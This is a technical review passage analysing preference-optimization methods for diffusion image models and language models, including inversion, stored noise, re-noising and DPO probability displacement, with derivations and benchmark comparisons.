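Strong guidance makes inversion less accurate, which may explain the lower PickScores at guidance scales of 5 and 7.5. It is harder to explain why inversion did better without the prompt than with it at a scale of 1. Lu and colleagues generated their test images with the prompt at a scale of 7.5, so the unprompted path belongs to a sampler they did not use. If fidelity to the sampler's own path were the main source of the gain, the prompt should have helped. In the SmPO-Diffusion experiments, the best scale was 1, which is at least consistent with the InPO finding that weak guidance works better.

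#### Stable Diffusion XL

On Stable Diffusion XL, InPO and Diffusion-DPO both start from the original weights, so the results avoid the problem of unequal starting weights. Pick-a-Pic's images are generally worse than the model's own, and fine-tuning on the winning images therefore lowers its median PickScore from 22.756 to 21.524. For this reason, Lu and colleagues do not fine-tune the model on them before applying InPO.

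When both methods start from the same weights, InPO scores 23.254 on PickScore and Diffusion-DPO scores 23.133. This lead of 0.121 is about a fifth of InPO's lead with fine-tuned weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5. InPO also leads on HPS, by 29.576 to 29.165, but trails on CLIP, by 38.627 to 38.865. In pairwise comparisons, InPO's image scores higher 66% of the time on HPS, 59% on PickScore and 47% on CLIP. Sixteen human participants also preferred InPO's images overall.

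Later comparisons still start the methods from different weights. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 comparison in *Towards Fine-Grained Attribution* (2026), InPO and the paper's own method start from fine-tuned weights, while the Diffusion-DPO results come from that method's released checkpoint.

#### Separating inversion from smoothing

The SmPO-Diffusion experiments add the parts of the method one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

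| Version | PickScore | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | – |
| With inversion | 21.72 | 0.43 |
| With the correction pass | 21.87 | 0.15 |
| With smoothed labels | 22.08 | 0.21 |

Inversion and its correction together account for 0.58 of the 0.79 gain, and smoothing accounts for the rest. But fine-tuning on the winners alone gives 21.64, only 0.08 less than the version with inversion. The researchers do not state which weights their Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs started from. If the runs started from a fine-tuned model, as the same team recommends for InPO, much of the apparent gain from inversion would again come from the starting model.

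The effect of the correction pass is easier to interpret, provided that the versions with and without it share a starting point. In that case, the 0.15 gain comes from a more accurate inversion, which is consistent with InPO's improvement from extra steps.

The gain from smoothing, by contrast, may partly reflect the use of PickScore both to label the training data and to evaluate the model. Lu and colleagues saw this effect when they relabelled Pick-a-Pic with automatic scores and retrained InPO. Using PickScore or HPS to choose the winners raised the model's score on that same metric, without any change to the path.

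The two papers appear to have used the same test, since SmPO-Diffusion's baseline figures of 21.29 and 21.64 closely match the mean scores in InPO's supplement. InPO's own mean there is 21.92. If so, SmPO-Diffusion would be slightly behind InPO before smoothing, and its lead would depend on labels from the reward model that also scores it.

### Inversion-DPO and its printed loss

Li and colleagues criticise Diffusion-DPO for rebuilding the path with noise and for needing four error terms. Their method inverts the winner and the loser completely, in 20, 40 or 80 steps, and sums the log-ratio over the whole path. The published loss is simpler than Diffusion-DPO's, but its derivation has a serious problem.

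Li and colleagues assume that the current model made the path, so x_{t−1} has mean μ_θ(x_t) and variance σ_t². Averaging the log-ratio of a single step over x_{t−1} then gives

average log-ratio = ‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

The means differ only because the noise predictions differ. After dropping the weights on individual steps, Li and colleagues arrive at

L = −log sigmoid( β Σ_t [ ‖ε_θ(x_t^w) − ε_ref(x_t^w)‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_t^l) − ε_ref(x_t^l)‖² ] )

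This loss has two squared differences where Diffusion-DPO has four squared errors. The formula is shorter but requires just as many predictions, because each difference still needs one from both models. Dropping the weights also hides the problem that they contain 1/σ_t², which is infinite for the deterministic sampler that inversion assumes.

#### A reward for any departure

The winner's term grows whenever the current model's prediction moves away from the reference model's, in any direction. Suppose that at some state on the winner's path, the reference model predicts noise of 0.50, but 0.40 would lead more accurately to the winning image. Current predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 both give a squared difference of 0.01, so the loss is the same for both, although 0.40 makes the winner easier to generate and 0.60 makes it harder.

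This reward is also unbounded, so the loss keeps falling as the predictions on the winner's path move further from the reference, even if the images get worse. Ordinary DPO penalizes movement away from the reference, but this formula rewards it on winners. On losers, the formula keeps the current model close to the reference instead of making the losing image less likely.

The squared differences cannot be negative, so by this formula no image can become less likely than it was under the reference model. But probabilities must add up to one, so a model that makes some images more likely must make others less likely. The formula is wrong because it lets x_{t−1} vary freely around the current model's mean, dropping the path posterior's condition that every path end at the stored image.

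#### No gradient at the start

The gradient of ‖ε_θ − ε_ref‖² is proportional to ε_θ − ε_ref. Training normally begins with two identical copies of the model, so the gradient is zero for every winner and loser. Small numerical differences between the copies might get training started, but its first direction would then depend on those accidental differences, because any departure from the reference model on a winner's path counts as an improvement.

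The original path log-ratio also starts at zero, but its gradient does not. The log-ratio compares each model's prediction with the actual next state, which stays fixed during the update. Li and colleagues replace that state with an average that depends on the current model, which removes the information about which direction to update the model.

#### A sign that depends on who made the path

In the derivation, the current model makes the path. But the caption of the overview figure says that the inverted path comes from the reference model, and the paper's section on limitations agrees. In that case x_{t−1} is centred on μ_ref(x_t), and the average log-ratio is

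−‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

The minus sign reverses the loss, so training would keep the current model close to the reference on winners and push it away on losers. The two versions are equal only at the start, when both are zero.

The caption describes a model that learns to match the winner's noise and diverge from the loser's. This fits the reversed sign better than the printed one, because on a path that the reference model inverted, the winner's noise is roughly the reference model's prediction. The caption would also fit a loss with a fixed target noise, such as InPO's, which does have a useful gradient from the first update.

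These objections apply to the printed formula, but the training run may not have followed it exactly. Li and colleagues built their released code on the Diffusion-DPO implementation. Their models also improved in ways that would be surprising if the gradient had been zero or its direction accidental.

### Inversion-DPO's results

The table shows Li and colleagues' main results alongside a more closely matched test. Diffusion-DPO trains on one random state per image, so in the matched test Inversion-DPO also used a single random state from the inverted path. PickScore and CLIP are on their original scales in this table, so 0.212 corresponds to 21.2 in the InPO results.

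| Model | Training | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 0.223 | 0.334 | 6.07 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 0.340 | 6.05 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Inversion-DPO, one state | 0.228 | 0.341 | 6.11 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Inversion-DPO, whole path | 0.232 | 0.341 | 6.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.207 | 0.320 | 5.61 |
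| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.212 | 0.324 | 5.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Inversion-DPO, one state | 0.212 | 0.325 | 5.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Inversion-DPO, whole path | 0.212 | 0.325 | 5.74 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, the headline PickScore gain over Diffusion-DPO is 0.005, but it falls to 0.001 in the matched test. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, neither version improves PickScore when scores are rounded to three decimals. Li and colleagues take the matched test as evidence that inversion is necessary, but the differences are too small to support such a strong conclusion.

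The test may also understate the benefit of inversion, because its Diffusion-DPO scores, which are identical to those in the main results, appear to come from the officially released model. When Li and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion XL with their own more limited hardware, it scored only 0.2245. The one-state version of Inversion-DPO would lead that run by about 0.0035.

#### What the whole path changes

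The rest of the headline gain appears only when training uses the whole path. PickScore on Stable Diffusion XL was 0.228 with 20 inversion steps, 0.229 with 40 and 0.232 with 80. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to more accurate inversion. But if the loss sums over every state, as in the formula, the 80-step version also trains on four times as many states per image as the 20-step one. Training one model on 80 random states from an 80-step path and another on 80 from a 20-step path with interpolated states would help separate the two effects.

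The extra states also affect the claim that Inversion-DPO trains more than twice as fast. The 20-step version reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 updates, while the retrained Diffusion-DPO needed 2,000 to reach 0.2245. Evaluating both models on both images at 20 states takes 80 network predictions per pair, while Diffusion-DPO takes 4. If each update covered the whole path, Inversion-DPO used far more computation despite needing fewer updates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra inference increases training time.

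InPO and Inversion-DPO also report different results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Starting from the base model, InPO beat Diffusion-DPO by 0.489, with scores multiplied by 100. Inversion-DPO showed no gain to within about 0.1 on the same scale, even with up to 80 inversion steps to InPO's 10. The two methods use different losses and training settings, and the test prompts may differ too. Still, a more accurate path was evidently not enough by itself to reproduce InPO's improvement.

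#### The human comparison

Ten people compared images from Inversion-DPO with images from two other models, using 500 randomly selected pairs for each comparison. They chose Inversion-DPO's image over Diffusion-DPO's 72.67% of the time and over the untrained Stable Diffusion XL's 66.53%.

These results are odd because, under the Bradley-Terry model, they imply that the same people would prefer the untrained model to Diffusion-DPO about 57% of the time, although Diffusion-DPO has the higher PickScore and CLIP score. Participants chose the image that best matched the prompt, so the study did not measure overall preference. CLIP scores also measure how well an image matches its prompt, and they are almost equal for Inversion-DPO and Diffusion-DPO. The 72.67% figure is weak evidence about inversion because the study had only ten participants and compared the whole-path method with Diffusion-DPO,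 so the figure also includes the effect of the extra training states.

#### Training on the model's own images

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with less source mismatch. They took 2,785 descriptions of complex scenes, each listing the objects and the relations between them, and used an existing scene-generation model to make four images for each. They chose the winners and losers by the average of two automatic scores.

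After Inversion-DPO training, the version based on Stable Diffusion XL improved from 0.792 to 0.830 on a measure of whether the right objects appeared, and from 0.703 to 0.739 on a measure of the relations between them. FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, fell from 26.7 to 25.1 (lower is better). Unlike the Pick-a-Pic images, these training images came from a model of the kind being trained, so inversion had a better chance of finding typical noise. However, there was no Diffusion-DPO run on the same images, so the improvement could come from the new preference data alone. Since Li and colleagues generated the images themselves, they could also have saved the starting noise instead of estimating it.

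## Storing the starting noise or sampling new outputs

Developers who generate their own training images can save the starting noise, or every intermediate state, while the sampler runs, so they don't need inversion. They can also keep generating new images as the model changes, so that the training data always come from a recent version of it. But many methods that do this discard the new sampling paths and add fresh noise to the finished images.

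### PNAPO keeps the starting noise

Lu and colleagues built their noise-tracked dataset for Prior Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (PNAPO), which they presented at ICML in 2026. They estimate the states between each image and its stored noise x_T by drawing a straight line from one to the other.

The loss is FlowDPO's, except that it uses the stored x_T instead of a random one. The model to be trained, either FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, generates both images of a pair in 50 steps at a guidance scale of 1. The image with the higher HPS becomes the winner.

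PNAPO also varies β during training, which Lu and colleagues call dynamic regularization. They multiply β by 2 sigmoid(g) − 1, where g is the gap between the two HPS scores, so pairs with nearly equal scores have little effect. They also gradually halve β between updates 1,000 and 2,000.

The table shows median scores on FLUX for 3,200 test prompts.

| Training | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 |
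| Winners only | 23.09 | 29.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| With stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 |
| With dynamic regularization | 23.00 | 30.96 |
| With both | 23.19 | 31.71 |

Stored noise alone adds 0.09 to PickScore and 0.24 to HPS. Dynamic regularization alone adds 0.03 and 0.12. Together they add 0.22 and 0.87, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The two changes may reinforce each other, but the differences are small enough that some of the pattern could be variation between runs.

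Most of the extra gain comes from weighting pairs by their score gap. With stored noise and this weighting, but without gradually lowering β, the model already reaches 23.16 and 31.66. The rise in HPS is weaker evidence than the rise in PickScore because HPS also supplies the training labels and weights. Stored noise alone scores slightly lower on PickScore than training on the winners.

Lu and colleagues also report that PNAPO took 35.2 GPU-hours on FLUX, compared with 422.4 for Diffusion-DPO, and 20.8 compared with 249.6 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, exactly one-twelfth as many in both cases. Storing the noise does not reduce the computation per update, because both losses need the same four network predictions per pair. Diffusion-DPO must therefore have trained for longer or less efficiently, and the totals do not measure how good each model was after equal computation. They also exclude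 the two million network evaluations needed to generate 40,000 images in 50 steps each. A developer with a suitable public dataset would avoid that computation.

### Straight lines and curved paths

Lu and colleagues offer an inequality as proof that stored noise reduces path error. Let D(x_T) be the KL divergence of the interpolated middle states from those the model passes through, given the image and the starting noise. The two errors are then

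PNAPO: average of D(x_T) over p_θ(x_T | x_0)

fresh noise: KL(q(x_T) ‖ p_θ(x_T | x_0)) + average of D(x_T) over q(x_T)

The second line follows from the chain rule for KL divergence and contains an extra term that cannot be negative. Lu and colleagues conclude that the fresh-noise error is at least as large, but the chain rule alone does not prove this because the two averages of D use different distributions of starting noise.

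A small example shows how the inequality can fail. Suppose there are only two starting noises, A and B, and a fresh draw gives A 90% of the time. B leads to a certain image nine times as often as A does, so runs that end at this image started from A and B equally often. If D is 0 for A and 4 for B, PNAPO's error is 2. The fresh-noise error is 0.77, of which 0.37 comes from the wrong starting noise and 0.40 from the middle states. Stored noise does worse here because it is B more often than fresh noise is, and interpolation from B is poor.

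PNAPO's sampler is deterministic, so both sides of the inequality are infinite for any curved path, and distances between states are more useful. In the earlier example of a perfect flow between N(0, 1) noise and N(0, 1) images, the path to an output of 2 starts at 2 and passes through 1.41 halfway. The straight line between the stored noise and the image stays at 2, so it misses the halfway state by 0.59. A line from fresh noise misses it by 0.65 (root mean square), which is hardly worse. Stored noise helps much more near the start of generation. At t = 0.9, its error is 0.19, while the error from fresh noise is 1.85.

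#### What the stored pair can teach

When the right starting noise is known, straighter sampling paths give the model less to learn from at the start of training. The loss compares the network's velocity with x_T − x_0. The sampler followed that same velocity from x_T to x_0, so x_T − x_0 is exactly the network's average velocity along the path. If the path were perfectly straight, the network would already match the target at every point. The squared error would then be zero for both winner and loser, so the first update would have no gradient.

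When the path curves there is a gradient, but it may mainly change the route. Suppose that an update to the Gaussian flow adds a small shift a(t) to the velocity. A shift at time t moves the output in proportion to a(t)/√((1−t)² + t²), so it changes the true margin about 1.4 times as much halfway as at either end. The stored-noise estimate multiplies this true effect by

2(2t−1) / √((1−t)² + t²)

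which is −2 at the image end, 0 halfway and 2 at the noise end. The factors on either side of halfway are equal and opposite. A gradient step on the shift therefore changes the velocity in opposite directions early and late, and the outputs stay where they were. With fresh noise, the factor is 2t/√((1−t)² + t²), which is never negative, so the outputs move the right way.

This is expected for the winners, because Liu, Gong and Liu straighten a model's paths with the same regression on the model's own pairs of noise and image. The example has one dimension and covers only the first update. FLUX's paths curve in more complicated ways, and PNAPO did improve FLUX's scores. But the calculation shows that a more accurate path does not guarantee a better learning signal if the loss was designed for random noise.

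PNAPO also cannot repair existing datasets. Lu and colleagues say they cannot fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on images from FLUX, because the starting noise belongs to a different model. Stored noise therefore helps only where source mismatch is already small.

### Training on the sampled path

Other methods avoid reconstruction entirely by training on the states the sampler passed through. DDPO, an early example, treats generation as a series of decisions, as Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, explain. At each step the situation is x_t, the decision is the choice of x_{t−1}, and the only reward is for the finished image. The gradient is an average over saved paths:

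Σ_t [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t)] ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) r(x_0)

Here p_old is the model as it was when it generated the paths. The ratio is an importance weight that lets the developer update the model several times before generating new paths. Each term corrects for one step only, whereas an exact correction would multiply ratios across steps.

D3PO applies the same idea to preference pairs. It saves the paths of two images and raises the winner's step probabilities relative to the loser's, so it needs no separate reward model.

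Flow-GRPO applies DDPO's approach to flow models, using a noisy sampler and comparing each reward with the group average. To prevent large changes, it stops rewarding a step once that step's probability ratio leaves a narrow band around 1.

These ratios are heavily skewed for large images. Suppose the new mean for a step lies two standard deviations from the old one, measured across all the values in the image together. Over paths from the old model, the ratio still averages 1, but its median is 0.14 and it exceeds 1 in 16% of cases. A band centred on 1 therefore affects increases and decreases very differently.

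*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by centring the logarithms of the ratios. It also reduces the computation needed for sampling by using a tree of paths. Generation starts as one path and splits in three at three steps, which gives 27 images. With splits at steps 2, 3 and 4 of 6, this takes 68 network evaluations instead of the 162 needed for separate runs. Only the three splits add noise, so only they enter the path probability. On FLUX, TMPO cut training time by up to 27% compared with earlier methods.

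Sampled paths are exact only for the sampler that made them. TMPO trains on 6-step paths with noise at the splits but evaluates the model with 28 steps. Its training images and paths may therefore differ from those the model produces for users.

Training on exact paths also does not prevent the model from producing less varied images. Barceló and colleagues trained a face generator with DDPO and raised its average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, but the faces became much more alike and clustered around the highest-scoring original. TMPO tries to prevent this with a different training goal, which aims to make each path's share of its group's total probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the path's reward. A path that exceeds its share loses probability even if its reward is high. Across three tasks, TMPO raised measures of diversity by an average of 9.1% over earlier methods.

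Barceló and colleagues propose a compromise between sampled and rebuilt paths. They add noise to a finished image up to an intermediate step, run the sampler from there several times, and train on the newly sampled part of each path. Only the first state is rebuilt. Because the earliest steps aren't trained, the images vary more in broad layout than with DDPO.

### New images with fresh noise

DiffusionNFT samples new images but not paths. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, describe this procedure:

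1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, and keep only the finished images.
2. Compare each image's reward with the group average and convert it to a number r between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is average.
3. Add fresh noise to each image and compute the flow error of two branches, which are the same mixtures of v_old and v_θ that FlowCPO uses.
4. Multiply the preferred branch's error by r and the rejected branch's error by 1 − r, and update v_θ to reduce the sum.
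5. Move the copy of the model that generates images part of the way towards the new weights, discard the old images and start again.

Diffusion-DPO can work the same way, and the software library VeRL-Omni does this by default (VeRL-Omni, *Diffusion-DPO*, 2026). For each prompt, its example recipe generates 16 images with the current model, takes those with the highest and lowest rewards as winner and loser, and adds the same fresh noise to both. At 35 steps per image, making one pair takes at least 560 network evaluations, while the loss itself takes 4. The recipe uses none of the 35 states that the sampler passed through to make each image.

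#### Why path error remains

Generating new images removes most source mismatch because the endpoints come from the current model or a recent copy. Some mismatch remains if the copy lags behind the current model, or if the training sampler uses fewer steps than the later sampler or a different guidance scale.

Sampling new outputs does not remove path error, because training still reconstructs each path by adding fresh noise to the output. A deterministic sampler follows a single path to each output, and fresh noise almost never matches it. With a noisy sampler, fresh noise is suitable only if the network accurately denoises its own outputs.

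Zheng and colleagues argue that their method, DiffusionNFT, preserves this property, which they call forward consistency. Training on sampled steps can turn the network into a chain of unrelated Gaussian steps whose states no longer resemble noised images. DiffusionNFT fits the network to noised images, as pre-training does.

However, the solution they derive does not have this property in general. Let r̄(x_t) be the average r among the images that could have produced x_t. Their optimal velocity corresponds to multiplying the old density of x_t by exp(2r̄(x_t)/γ), where γ is the mixing coefficient of the branches. At t = 0, this reweights the distribution of images by exp(2r/γ). Adding noise to the reweighted images would multiply the old density of x_t by the corresponding average of exp(2r/γ), which is generally larger than exp(2r̄(x_t)/γ).

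For example, suppose γ = 1 and a noisy state is equally likely to have come from an image with r = 0 or one with r = 1. DiffusionNFT's solution gives this state a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, while a consistent denoiser would need (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19. The two weights agree wherever the noisy state determines r. Small updates keep the difference small, but each round can add to it. Path error can therefore return even when the images are new and the optimization is perfect.

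DiffusionNFT nevertheless performs well in practice. Without guidance, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Across four tasks, Zheng and colleagues found DiffusionNFT between 3 and 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. The methods differ in their loss, sampler and use of guidance, so the speed-up is not evidence that fresh noise gives better states.

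### When the network does not match its own images

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, November 2026) analyses what happens when the denoising condition fails. For each noisy state x_t, let v_q be the average of x_T − x_0 over all the training images and noises that could have produced x_t. A perfectly consistent model has v_θ = v_q.

Luo shows that DiffusionNFT, AWM and a related method called DGPO, which learns from preferences within groups of images, all contain the same core loss:

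(R − b) ‖v_θ(x_t) − (x_T − x_0)‖²

R is the image's reward and b is a baseline, usually the group average. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Here it does change the gradient unless v_θ = v_q. Writing m for the average reward of the images that could have produced x_t, the gradient with respect to the velocity contains the unwanted term

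2(m − b)(v_θ − v_q)

Luo treats this as two effects. The part with m pulls the model towards the training images, including any flaws left by a sampler with too few steps. The part with b, which Luo calls baseline-induced drift, pushes the model away from those images.

For example, let v_q = 1.0, v_θ = 1.2 and b = 0.6. At a state where m = 0.4, the pull is 0.16 and the push is 0.24. The push is larger, so training moves v_θ further from 1.0. This widens the gap, which makes the next push stronger. At a state where m = 0.8, the pull is larger and the gap shrinks.

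The instability comes from states with below-average rewards, where the loss is lower when the model denoises badly, as it is for the loser of a DPO pair. Blaming the baseline alone is therefore slightly misleading. If every image had a reward of 0.6, the baseline would make the pull and the push cancel exactly, as they should when there is nothing to prefer. Without a baseline, the model would keep moving towards its training images even though none was better than the others.

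Luo says a gap between v_θ and v_q can come from guidance, old or otherwise off-policy images, or imperfect training. When the images are new and the sampler is unguided, the gap is a form of path error, because noised outputs do not follow the model's own denoising paths. Images from an older model add source mismatch, which the formula does not separate from path error.

#### Anchoring the loss to the images

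Luo's method, iTDM, trains a small auxiliary network to estimate v_q by ordinary denoising on the same images. The reward gradient then uses v_q − (x_T − x_0) in place of v_θ − (x_T − x_0). This difference averages to zero at every x_t, so adding a constant to all the rewards has no effect, however far v_θ has moved. This holds exactly only if the auxiliary network estimates v_q exactly. A separate penalty keeps v_θ near the reference model.

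The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. "Frozen" means that all the training images came from the original model.

| Training images | Test | Before training | AWM | DiffusionNFT | DGPO | iTDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, no guidance | GenEval | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| New, no guidance | OCR | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New, guided | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
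| New, guided | OCR | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Frozen, guided | GenEval | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Frozen, guided | OCR | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The results mostly fit the analysis. Without guidance, iTDM barely beats the best alternative. With guidance, it leads by 0.20 on OCR, and DiffusionNFT with frozen images ends up worse than the untrained model. When Luo removed the terms in AWM and DiffusionNFT that keep v_θ close to its recent versions, training stalled or collapsed, which suggests that those terms had been limiting the drift.

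AWM and DGPO scored about 0.1 higher on OCR with frozen images than with new guided ones. This is harder to explain, because frozen images should increase the mismatch. Errors may build up when a drifting model generates its own next batch, whereas frozen images stay the same. Differences in tuning could also be responsible.

The baselines may also have performed below their potential. On GenEval, AWM and DiffusionNFT both scored higher in their own developers' experiments than in Luo's. Luo used the same strength of regularization towards the reference model for every method, which is fair in one sense but may suit some methods better than others.

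Luo also compared iTDM with Diffusion-DPO on the same frozen pairs of the model's own guided images. iTDM scored higher on GenEval (0.77 vs. 0.69), OCR (0.87 vs. 0.78) and PickScore (22.11 vs. 21.87). Because both methods used the same images, the data can't explain the difference. But both methods also rebuild intermediate states by adding fresh noise to finished images, so the comparison measures the benefit of a different loss on rebuilt states and doesn't show how much using the sampler's own states would add.

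iTDM does not make the model fully consistent either. Its ideal solution multiplies the reference model's density at each noise level by exp(m/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. This again exponentiates an average reward where a consistent denoiser would average the exponentials.

### Comparing sampled and re-noised states

The AWM experiments suggested that sampled-path methods learn slowly because their targets are noisy. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a single derivation that covers Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT.

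The derivation starts from the probability ratio for a whole noisy path. For small updates, the ratio's gradient moves the velocity towards the random noise that happened to occur in high-reward runs. This is right on average but very noisy. The noise term can provably be replaced by the gradient of the expected reward with respect to x_t without changing the average. Training can then use the direction from the current state that leads to better images, instead of the one random direction in which the sampler happened to move.

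One estimate of that gradient needs only the finished image:

−((1−t)/t) × A × [(x_t − x_0)/t − v_old(x_t)]

where A is the image's reward relative to its group. This leads to the losses of AWM and DiffusionNFT. Flow-GRPO's estimate uses the random noise from a single sampler step, and its scale grows as the steps get smaller. Halfway along the path, at the noise level that exactly reverses the noising process, the noise is multiplied by 2.2 with 10 steps and by 4.5 with 40. The estimate from the finished image does not depend on the number of steps.

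Xu and colleagues report that changing the estimate closes the efficiency gap between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT. If so, the choice of states cannot explain much of that gap. However, the derivation of the image-based estimate assumes that v_old is close to the average velocity of the noised outputs, and Luo's drift occurs when this assumption fails. The result is therefore most reassuring for new images from a model that is still a good denoiser, and much less so for stale or strongly guided data.

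*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) likewise describes re-noising methods as significantly faster than Flow-GRPO, and cites a study that credits much of the benefit to estimating likelihoods with the ELBO. Faster training doesn't show that the paths are more accurate, because a low-variance estimate can speed up training over a few thousand updates even if it is slightly biased.

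A more closely controlled experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares re-noising at the sampler's own time steps with re-noising at uniformly random times, using either one or eight noised copies of each image. The sampler's time steps gave rewards of 0.972 with one copy and 0.975 with eight. Uniform times gave 0.964 and 0.953, and the reward in the uniform run with eight copies fell by a further 0.086 before training ended.

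The sampler in this experiment never evaluated the network below t = 0.43, but uniform sampling of t placed 43% of the training there, using the right images at noise levels that played no part in generating them. Both versions used fresh noise, so the experiment isolates the choice of times. Testing the effect of matching the states as well would require saving each x_t from a noisy sampler, then training one model on those states and another on fresh-noise states at the same times, with the same images and target x_0 for both.

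## Text models with and without a hidden path

Comparing text models helps to separate source mismatch from path error. Most language models generate text from left to right, so the finished text contains the full path and only source mismatch can arise. Masked diffusion language models can have both errors, because they fill in blanks and the finished text does not show the order in which they filled them.

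### Scoring another model's answer exactly

A left-to-right model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For an answer y with tokens y_1, ..., y_L, the log-probability is a sum:

log p_θ(y | c) = log p_θ(y_1 | c) + log p_θ(y_2 | c, y_1) + ... + log p_θ(y_L | c, y_1, ..., y_{L−1})

One run of the network on the finished answer gives every term, whether the same model, another model or a person wrote it. (The dataset must keep all the text. If a model reasons in writing and the dataset keeps only its conclusion, the path is hidden again, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion.)

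Source mismatch remains. The score of a foreign answer can be exact even if the model would practically never write that answer.

*CroCo* (2026) compares DPO training of EuroLLM-9B on its own answers with training on answers from a different model, aya-3B, keeping everything else fixed. Training on its own answers came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's answers, the gains over the baseline never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative. Those answers had some training value, since aya-3B itself came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own output. But a 9-billion-parameter model may have less to learn from a smaller one, so answer quality could still explain part of the gap.

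Another model's answers can also be better training data than a model's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base reached a higher length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark when trained on pairs by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than when trained on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, did better with their own answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which also varies only the data source, finds that on-policy answers help mainly on tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended ones such as creative writing.

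All these differences arise even when likelihoods are exact. If an image model improves when trained on its own images, the gain may therefore come from the images rather than from better paths.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Even with exact scoring, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected answer's log-probability falls further than the preferred answer's. If the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.01, the log-ratios are −0.41 and −2.30. The margin rises from 0 to 1.90 and the loss falls, although the model now gives the preferred answer a third less often. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss is lowest when the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, regardless of the preferred answer's.

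Shared weights cause this outcome, which the loss permits. If training could adjust each answer's score separately, an update would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's and leave the others unchanged, which would make the winner more likely. In a network, the scores depend on the same weights, so changing one also changes the scores of related answers.

Suppose a model answers No, Never or Yes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training can change only one internal number h, which adds −h, −2h and +h to the three scores (the log-probabilities before normalisation). If people prefer No to Never, raising h increases the margin between those two scores. At h = 1 the margin has grown by 1, but the probabilities are 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51, so the model now answers Yes more than half the time.

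*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes the same effect in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers such as Yes, Sure, No and Never. The preferred answer's probability fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When the two answers had similar meanings, the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

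In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average log-likelihood of preferred and rejected answers also fell on held-out test data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an idealised update makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current model. A preferred answer can therefore lose probability if its implied reward is already too high. As a remedy, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes replacing the divergence in the DPO penalty.

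Since this happens without any reconstruction, a fall in the winner's probability is not in itself a sign of path error.

### Models that fill in blanks

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank, and a rule selects which predictions to keep, often the most confident ones. The 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA works this way. In pre-training, the network learns to restore tokens hidden at random.

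An answer of L tokens has L! possible filling orders if the model fills one blank at a time, and more if it can fill several at once. The probability of the answer is a sum over all these orders. Preference training usually replaces the logarithm of this probability with the ELBO, which here is the average log-probability of the text over random filling orders.

Random masking estimates this average without stepping through any order. Training draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. It then adds up the network's log-probabilities for the hidden tokens and divides the sum by t.

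Take the four-token answer "She plays the violin". The table gives invented probabilities for each token when the model fills it in.

| Filling order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | She, 0.2 | plays, 0.1 | the, 0.5 | violin, 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Violin first | violin, 0.02 | plays, 0.5 | the, 0.8 | She, 0.5 | 0.004 |

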